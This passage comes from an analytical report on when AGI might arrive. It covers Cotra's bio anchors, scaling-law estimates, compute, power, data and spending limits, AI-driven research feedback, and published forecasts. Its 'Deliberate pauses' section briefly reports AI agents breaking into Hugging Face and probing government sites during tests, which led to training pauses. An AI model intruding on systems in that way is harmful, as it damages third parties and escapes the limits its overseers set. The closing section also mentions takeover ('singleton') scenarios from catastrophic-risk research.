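| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that the requirement is higher than any of these.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are both multiplications. For the lifetime anchor, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ in total. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, mainly because AI systems already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then moved the median up to 10²⁸, because a company would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little computation. For the evolution anchor, she took a typical ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ operations a second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is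 10⁴¹.

The three horizon anchors use a longer formula:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra assumed a network that runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Scaling laws then give the number of examples it needs. The training compute also depends on what she calls the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback in about a second, but one that learns a new profession might get none for months or years. This was her biggest source of uncertainty, and it moves her median estimate of training compute by seven orders of magnitude.

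Cotra herself listed most of the anchors' weaknesses. The lifetime anchor requires either a network much smaller than the brain or one that learns about as efficiently as a child. The genome anchor implies that it would have cost about $2 million to train a system that could learn new video games the way a mouse-sized brain might, yet nobody had managed it. The evolution anchor is probably too high, because nothing pushed natural selection to use less computation. By her estimate, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, with less computation than our ancestors performed in one second.

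Another objection to all six anchors is that they record how much computation was enough for nature, and a neural network could need far more or far less. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors for similar reasons and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, complain that the method has many free variables and spreads its estimate over more than 20 orders of magnitude. The method also makes no predictions about AI below human level, so nobody can test it before human-level AI arrives.

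Cotra's original forecast centred on the 2050s. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had come to think that AI could transform the world without doing every job, and that short training examples were more likely to be enough.

Astral Codex Ten argues that progress since then has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. This seems to confuse the length of the examples a network learns from with the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Cotra's short horizon describes the examples, and the tasks may be much longer. Models that learned largely by predicting the next token now complete tasks that take people hours, which if anything supports the idea that short examples can teach longer skills. The retrospective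 is more convincing when it says the choice of anchor mattered little. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

### Estimates from scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu, both at Epoch AI, wanted to use the scaling laws directly. They imagine a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a human expert or a model wrote it. They argue that if the judge cannot tell even after reading a whole scientific paper, the model must be at least as competent as the people who write such papers.

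The loss above the floor, *L* − *E*, measures how much evidence the average token gives the judge. The number of tokens the judge needs, *k*, is therefore approximately:

*k* = 1.76 × *s* / (*L* − *E*)

The 1.76 corresponds to 90% confidence, and *s* is how many times more text a human needs than a mathematically ideal judge.

For example, under Hoffmann's scaling law, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor. An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to identify it, and a human who needs 50 times as many would need about 350. Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is 5,600 tokens, which is 16 times as long. The loss above the floor would have to fall by the same factor, which under Hoffmann's law would take about 60 million times Chinchilla's compute, or between 10³¹ and 10³² FLOP.

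Barnett's own estimate is close to this. In Epoch AI's framework, he centres the requirement on 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

The main objection is that nobody knows *k* or *s*. With Hoffmann's exponents, a text ten times longer takes about three million times the compute. Epoch AI polled its staff about *k* and got an 80% range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone corresponds to about thirteen orders of magnitude of compute. The corrected exponents from the replication by Besiroglu and colleagues reduce this to about eleven. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring *s* by testing how quickly people can identify text from a model, which could reduce the uncertainty. However, *k* would still depend on which tasks one thinks matter.

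The method also gives an upper bound, because a model might do an expert's job long before it could pass for one, just as a program can beat every human at Go while playing moves no human would play. Epoch AI corrects for this by moving its estimates two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ in orders of magnitude, which turns 10³² into 10³⁰. The size of the correction is a judgement.

Forecasts that use the same method to estimate the requirement can still give different dates. With this approach, Epoch AI's interactive model gave a median of 2029, while Barnett's personal median in 2023 was 2045. He allowed for regulation, wars and other delays, and also defined transformative AI partly by its effects, such as world output growing by 30% in a year.

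### Extrapolation from existing models

A newer method starts from what AI models can already do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses these measurements to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

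Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates the trend. If the horizon doubles every 170 days, models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time about four years later. The post suggests that AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially.

A considerable advantage of this method is that it can be proved wrong sooner and more clearly than one based on evolutionary history. But it still requires someone to decide what length of task counts as AGI. Requiring year-long tasks instead of month-long ones would move the projected date about 1.7 years later at the same pace. The larger problem is that the measured tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can often check the result, so the trend may not hold for other work.

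Another problem with extrapolating from compute alone is that any fitted relation between compute and ability depends on whose models one includes. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' better algorithms.

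### From a requirement to a date

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published estimate as of September 2025. It also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. These figures give *C* and *g*, at least as long as the trend continues.

If AGI requires 10³⁰ FLOP, developers need 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4 used. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 4.7 years, until the middle of 2030. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, it takes 13.3 years, until about the start of 2039. So a requirement a million times larger delays AGI by less than nine years. Two people can therefore disagree enormously about the requirement and both expect AGI within a couple of decades. Uncertainty in the growth rate matters less, since developers would reach the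 larger requirement in 12 to 15 years if compute grew between fourfold and sixfold a year.

But this depends on growth staying fast, and there is already reason to doubt it will. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, and the largest training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever.

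Suppose the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year for five years and then 1.3-fold a year. After the first five years, the largest run would use 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A requirement of 10³⁰ would already have been met, so its date would not change. A requirement of 10³⁶ would still be 640,000 times larger. Reaching it would take another 51 years, or 56 in total, so AGI would arrive around 2081 instead of 2039. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds 1.4 years while growth is fast and almost nine years after the slowdown.

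These dates are also based on compute alone. Developers would need suitable data and training environments too, and a training run of that size would take months.

### Adding algorithmic progress

The calculation so far holds algorithms fixed, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result. To account for them, the formula can use the growth of effective compute, which is the growth of training compute multiplied by the yearly gain from algorithms.

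Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, and she assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecast implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7 times, mostly because algorithms improved threefold a year instead of 1.3 times. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the forecast date for transformative AI moved to 2030.

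*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from a factor of 5.3 down to 1.8 a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used scores from many benchmarks instead and found a somewhat higher rate, broadly consistent with earlier work.

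The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has published a much higher range for catch-up progress, 16 to 60 times a year. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls after that model comes out.

The table shows how many years after September 2025 developers would meet each requirement, if the requirement is stated in terms of 2025 algorithms. In the last column, growth in training compute slows to 1.3 times a year after five years, while algorithms keep improving at the same rate as before.

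| Yearly gain from algorithms | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 13.3 | 56 |
| 2.8× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 2.9 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| 16× (MIRI, low) | 1.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 60× (MIRI, high) | 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The MIRI rows are probably too fast for this purpose, because a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the stronger model's outputs. A company trying to build the first AGI has neither advantage. Algorithms also cannot improve without limit. Epoch AI's interactive model caps the total gain at a median of about five orders of magnitude beyond 2023. A gain of 60 times a year would reach that cap in less than three years.

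The second row is more plausible, and it changes the slow scenario most, from 56 years to about 11. But that result assumes algorithms keep improving at the same rate after compute growth slows. Epoch AI's framework gives reasons to doubt this, since researchers may need a lot of compute to test new algorithms, and some algorithms only work at large scale. If the algorithmic gain also fell to 1.3 times a year after five years, AGI would take about 21 years.

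The compute needed for AGI depends on which year's algorithms are assumed. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing them directly with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP leaves out five years of algorithmic progress. If efficiency tripled each year, it rose by a factor of about 240 over that time, making Grok 4's training equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, it reaches the medium-horizon anchor in 2030 and even the evolution anchor by 2036. The 2036 date is better evidence that training compute and algorithmic efficiency can't both keep growing this fast for that long than that AGI will arrive by then.

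### Multiplying the probabilities of many steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that all have to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. The calculations above instead estimate when one quantity will reach a threshold.

The first five are progress in technology and production:

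- suitable algorithms (60%)
- a way for AGI to learn faster than humans (40%)
- running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human (16%)
- cheap, capable robots (60%)
- a huge expansion of chip and power production (46%)

The other five are the probabilities of avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depressions (95%). The product of all ten is 0.4%.

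Much of this result comes from how the paper defines "transformative AGI". The system has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and be in use at scale. An expensive superhuman AGI is explicitly excluded. In this report's terms, the paper estimates the probability of AGI and wide deployment together. Without the steps for robots, mass production and running costs, the remaining probabilities multiply to about 9%, which is still low but more than twenty times higher.

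The lowest single estimate, for running costs, also depends on a disputed figure for how many operations the brain performs each second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it is 10²⁰ to 10²¹, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central estimate. They calculate that today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and expect it to improve by at most two orders of magnitude within 15 years. With Cotra's figure, most of that gap would disappear.

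A more general reply is that the steps are correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is easy, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But the chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because one success is strong evidence that AI is easy and that the other steps will succeed too. Once the first step succeeds, the second has an 82% chance.

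Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this objection and say that their probabilities are already conditional. For example, they assume that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than ours does. So the dispute is about whether they adjusted their probabilities enough. They doubt that AI would speed up hardware progress much. Anyone who thinks AGI would be good at designing chips and robots should raise several of their later probabilities together.

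The list may also leave out other routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps general to avoid this, and it is hard to see how AGI could transform the economy by 2043 without a great many chips. Their second step is easier to avoid. An AGI might learn a profession no faster than a person does, but it would need to learn it only once, because its developers could then copy it a million times. If two independent routes could each complete a step, and each has a 40% chance of working, the step has a 64% chance.

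### Late if true, early if false

The hypothesis could be true and AGI still not arrive until 2081, if AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, scaling slows early and algorithms do not improve. If the hypothesis is false because current methods can never learn continually, a researcher might still invent a method in 2028 that can, and that method might need no more compute than companies already have.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's long timeline, arguing that if the existing paradigm would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. The retrospective adds that no replacement had appeared by 2026, and that expectations had moved earlier because deep learning itself progressed quickly.

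A forecast therefore has to combine both cases:

P(AGI by 2040) = P(true) × P(by 2040 if true) + P(false) × P(by 2040 if false)

Someone who is 70% confident in the hypothesis, and who thinks AGI by 2040 has a 60% chance if it is true and a 15% chance if it is false, should put the overall probability of AGI by 2040 at 46.5%. Another person who is equally confident in the hypothesis, but expects AGI to require a lot of scaling and scaling to slow early, might replace the 60% with 10% and get an overall probability of 11.5%.

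## How long computing power, data and spending can keep growing

Scaling needs chips, electricity, training data and money, and it will slow when any of them runs short. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates how large a training run each physical constraint would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
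| Power across linked US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time chips take to compute and exchange results. A network must finish learning from one batch of examples before it starts the next, so beyond some point adding chips no longer makes training faster.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, then chips. Reaching that scale from Grok 4 requires training compute to grow 3.3-fold a year for five years. If compute instead kept to its trend of growing fivefold a year, it would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030. That is near the top of the estimated range that US power could support, so anyone who extends the trend to 2030 is assuming that supplies turn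 out well.

### Chips and memory

In 2024, chip makers were short of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, besides processors. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it working, and advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Researchers use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit of computing power. Given manufacturers' expansion plans, Epoch AI expected a single company to have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s for one training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

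By January 2026 the world had just over 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach nearly 600 million at the start of 2030, and Epoch AI's central estimate for one training run is about a sixth of that. The 2.5-fold rate is how fast new capacity has grown recently, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

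AI companies can also increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started with a quarter and their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using every AI chip in the world within about three years. After that, their use could grow no faster than the supply.

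### Electric power

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips should reduce the power needed fourfold, less precise arithmetic twofold, and longer training runs threefold, or 24-fold in all. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts (GW). In a later paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so it has enough power in total, but no single industrial site has ever received as much as these runs would need.

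Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site, one of the largest, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 GW and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Running at 40% of its theoretical speed for 100 days, it could perform 2.4 to 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. That is five to ten times the computation used to train Grok 4. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, a single site could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three to four years, which is roughly what Epoch AI forecast in 2024.

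The record may not keep doubling that quickly, because bigger sites take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s in 122 days, but Epoch AI considers one to two years more typical, and Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, will take four to five. Build time matters most if companies want to see how one generation of models performs before they pay for the next. If each cluster is ten times larger than the last, compute grows tenfold a year when they wait one year for each, but only 1.8-fold a year when they wait four. They can order earlier, but they would be committing tens of billions of dollars before knowing whether the last increase was worth it.

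Local opposition also causes delays. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 US data-centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion of cancellations over three years. This is still small next to what companies plan to spend. Companies can also pay for their own gas or solar plants, which take three to five years and would add about 40% to the cost of the chips. So electricity looks to me more like a source of delay than a fixed limit, at least until 2030.

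### Training data

A training run of Grok 4's size needs about 40 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion. The data requirement grows only as the square root of compute, but 800 trillion tokens is still more than today's web provides. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and that this will grow by half by 2030, but much of the text is junk.

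Wang, Li and Xu (2025), in *AI Scaling*, argue that developers have already used most of the good public text. The rest is either poor or written by AI, and training on it may make models worse. They conclude that simply making models larger is approaching its practical limits.

Epoch AI's estimate was more optimistic because it also counted images, video and audio, which could triple the supply, and assumed developers could train on the same data several times. Its estimate for 2030 ranges widely, from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, because Epoch AI was unsure how much of the data would be good enough and available, how often developers could reuse it, and how efficiently they could turn images, video and audio into tokens.

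Models could also get around the limit by generating their own training data. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that training on a system's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly. Reinforcement learning already works this way, because the model's attempts at a task become the data. The supply depends on how many tasks developers can build and how much compute they use for attempts, so a shortage of data partly becomes a shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI systems could help design the tasks. They also note that hardly anyone outside the AI companies knows how much those companies spend on data. I expect data to run out last in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an attempt, and much sooner in work that needs a human expert to judge every answer.

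### The financial ceiling

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Most of the recent increase is for AI, though the total also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

Until recently these companies could pay for data centres out of the money their businesses brought in. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of these four and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow, or sell shares.

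There is also a limit that no financing can avoid. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the four companies' plans already amount to 0.6% of it. If spending is multiplied by *g* each year, output grows at a rate *y*, and society will devote at most a share *s* of output to this, then:

years until the ceiling = log(*s* / 0.6%) / log(*g* / (1 + *y*))

With output growing 3% a year, the formula gives these times:

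| Highest share of world output | Spending doubles yearly | Grows 77% a year | Grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 5% | 3.2 years | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 10% | 4.2 years | 5.2 years | 7.5 years |

The share is debatable, but a ceiling five times higher would allow only 2.4 more years of doubling. The same limit applies to individual companies. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. If Anthropic's spending keeps quadrupling every year, by late 2029 it will be spending over $2.5 trillion a year, about 2% of world output.

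Once AI spending reaches its maximum share of economic output, it can grow only as fast as output. *From AGI to ASI* attributes the fourfold yearly growth in training compute to larger investments, which contribute a factor of about 2.5, and cheaper hardware, which contributes a factor of 1.5. If investment grew by 3% a year, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 5.3 years instead of 1.7.

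The limit on AI spending rises if AI itself raises output, so the date of AGI and the rate of economic growth depend on each other. If the systems of 2027 and 2028 fall short of AGI but still make the economy much more productive, investors will have both the money and a reason to pay for the next increase, and AGI will come sooner. If those systems add little, spending will level off, and AGI and the growth it would have brought will arrive later or not at all. Forecasters who use the compute trend to calculate a date for AGI are therefore already assuming something about growth before they estimate AGI's effect on it.

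Even very fast economic growth would not sustain the recent pace of scaling. If output grew 30% a year and the share spent on AI stayed fixed, compute would only about double each year, unless AI also made chips much cheaper. The recent pace depends on AI spending rising as a share of the economy each year, which has to end.

In practice, the limit may come earlier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, but outside investors fund most of the companies' spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that scaling will likely continue until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

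### Slowing from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about his series on AI and compute. The table above shows how the cost of scaling could cause a slowdown around then if investors will not spend more than 2% of world output.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to expect a slowdown. When it takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can increase spending on it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Progress that came from expanding a small budget item therefore becomes expensive quite suddenly, even if the method works as well as before.

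Spending had not slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's November figures show Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The same hardware is also doing more work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. We can't tell from these figures what will happen in 2028, however, and efficiency gains would have to keep accelerating to make up for a real stop in spending. I think growth in compute will probably slow before 2030, mainly for financial reasons, but that a slowdown as early as 2027 would require investors to lose confidence.

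### AI that does AI research

The inputs could also grow faster than past trends suggest if AI improves the algorithms that make compute useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its staff went from copying short snippets from a chatbot in 2023 to using agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

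OpenAI has published similar measurements. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, which would come to $150,000 over a working year. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks worth a few days of a researcher's time, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

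These figures measure how much the companies use AI and how much code it produces, not how much faster the algorithms improve. Eight times as much code could include a lot that nobody needed.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. Their condition is a product of three terms:

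return to research × effect of capabilities on research × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this term at 1. It measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the third term is 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

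There is almost no direct evidence for that middle term. As a rough check, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, so the real figure is probably even lower.

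I don't think this settles much, as Cunningham and colleagues largely admit. If the fourfold gain came entirely from the last eight points, the figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper cites estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 2.5-fold, for text prediction at the largest scale, to tenfold, for all of training. With research effort still tripling, the threshold would be 18% at the low estimate and 7% at the high one. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

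Feedback below the threshold still speeds up AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this feedback to the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of new infections each infection causes. If each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, roughly the ratio of 9% to 15%, they eventually add up to 2.5 times the first. If the ratio is above 1, the improvements keep growing until something else stops them.

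A shortage of computing power might slow AI research even if there were many more researchers. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments and 10% into final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares current research agents to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the branches it can reach, after which more hours of picking add little until someone builds a taller robot.

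The acceleration might also be narrow. Agents could get much better at improving benchmark scores in software and mathematics without finding out how a model could learn on the job or develop good judgement. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow form is more likely in the near term. It would bring AGI closer only if the narrow system later discovered how to produce the missing abilities, which they consider possible.

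### How explosive the growth could be

The simplest models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, use the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *A* measures the AI's ability or efficiency and *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. When AI does all the research and compute is fixed, *r* is 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra researchers add after allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is then faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β.

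Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that this equation treats improvement as continuous, although each round takes time to design, train and test, which he calls the generation time. If a round can never take less than a month, there are at most 120 rounds in a decade, and 120 finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. He proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. For example, if the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would take four years in total. He thinks it highly unlikely that training time can fall towards zero.

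Ord's result still allows a very fast takeoff, and he points out that nobody in this debate expects literally infinite growth. Even with a fixed generation time, growth can outpace any exponential if each round brings a large enough gain. The result matters more for physical inputs. New algorithms might take weeks to develop, but a chip factory or a power station takes years to build, so any feedback that depends on construction will be much slower.

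Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that the gains would last. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. From 1971 to 2014, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they needed huge increases in staff and money to sustain the pace. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the remaining problems would be harder for AI too. He adds that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time is eliminated and the rest cannot be reduced, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. As a caution against extrapolating rapid growth, he cites a 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026.

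This is a good argument against assuming that fast growth will continue, but diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues already include them in their calculation, and acceleration depends on whether growth in AI labour outweighs them. Thorstad is also arguing against a much larger claim than premise 3, about a machine that exceeds humans by about as much as humans exceed mice. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. If AGI is only a few orders of magnitude of effective compute away, a temporary burst of AI research could still be enough to reach it.

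### Deliberate pauses

AI companies sometimes pause training themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI paused most training and tool use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

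Trend lines for compute don't account for decisions to pause. A short pause probably delays AGI by no more than its own length, because the company keeps buying chips while it waits. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the same quarter as its pause. An industry-wide pause of a year or more would probably delay AGI by more than its own length, because companies without new models to sell would find it harder to raise money for the next data centre. The pauses discussed here all followed dangerous behaviour by capable models, or concern about it, so pauses may become longer and more frequent as scaling continues.

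## What published forecasts say about the arrival date

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, base their AI timeline on a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. They do not estimate dates themselves and call exact timing beyond the paper's scope. The paper lists several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe and sorts them by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the harm.

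Turchin and Denkenberger take a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061 from that survey. They add that around 10% of researchers expected it as early as 2023, and that a "robotic brain" with some grasp of language could appear as early as 2024. In their table, they also list 2100 as the date for a "singleton", an AI that has taken over the Earth. They derive none of these dates from scaling. The paper came out in May 2018, two years before the best-known scaling laws for language models, though bibliographies often date it to 2020.

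They make one timing estimate of their own, which is that successive teams would reach AGI about a week apart. They assume that about 100 teams are working on AGI and that all of them would succeed within two years of one another, at evenly spaced times. This is a guess about how close the race would be, and it is as consistent with AGI in 2030 as with AGI in 2100.

### Turchin's case for an early date

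Turchin included forecast dates in a paper he wrote at the end of 2018. The journal *Futures* published it in 2019 without the dates because reviewers worried that concrete predictions might encourage governments to pursue AI. Turchin (2021) restored the dates in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, reasoning that governments had committed themselves to AI anyway.

Turchin uses "before 2030" in the new title to mean that the probability of dangerous AI reaches about 10% by then, and he says he is not predicting the median date. He argues that people who plan for safety need the early end of the distribution, just as an engineer needs to know the earliest date a bridge might collapse. His "dangerous AI" is a wider category than AGI. It includes a system that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and a state that connects AI to its surveillance and nuclear forces.

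He offers five lines of evidence:

- **Hardware.** He takes 10¹⁶ operations a second as a cautious low estimate for the human brain. The supercomputer Summit could already do 20 times that, so he concludes that algorithms had become the main limit.
- **Network size.** If language models grew tenfold a year, they would have 100 trillion parameters by about 2024, roughly as many as the brain has synapses.
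- **Surveys.** He reads the 2017 survey as giving AGI a 12.5% chance by 2027 and about 15% by 2030.
- **Accelerating history.** Several models in which the pace of history speeds up towards infinity reach that point around 2030.
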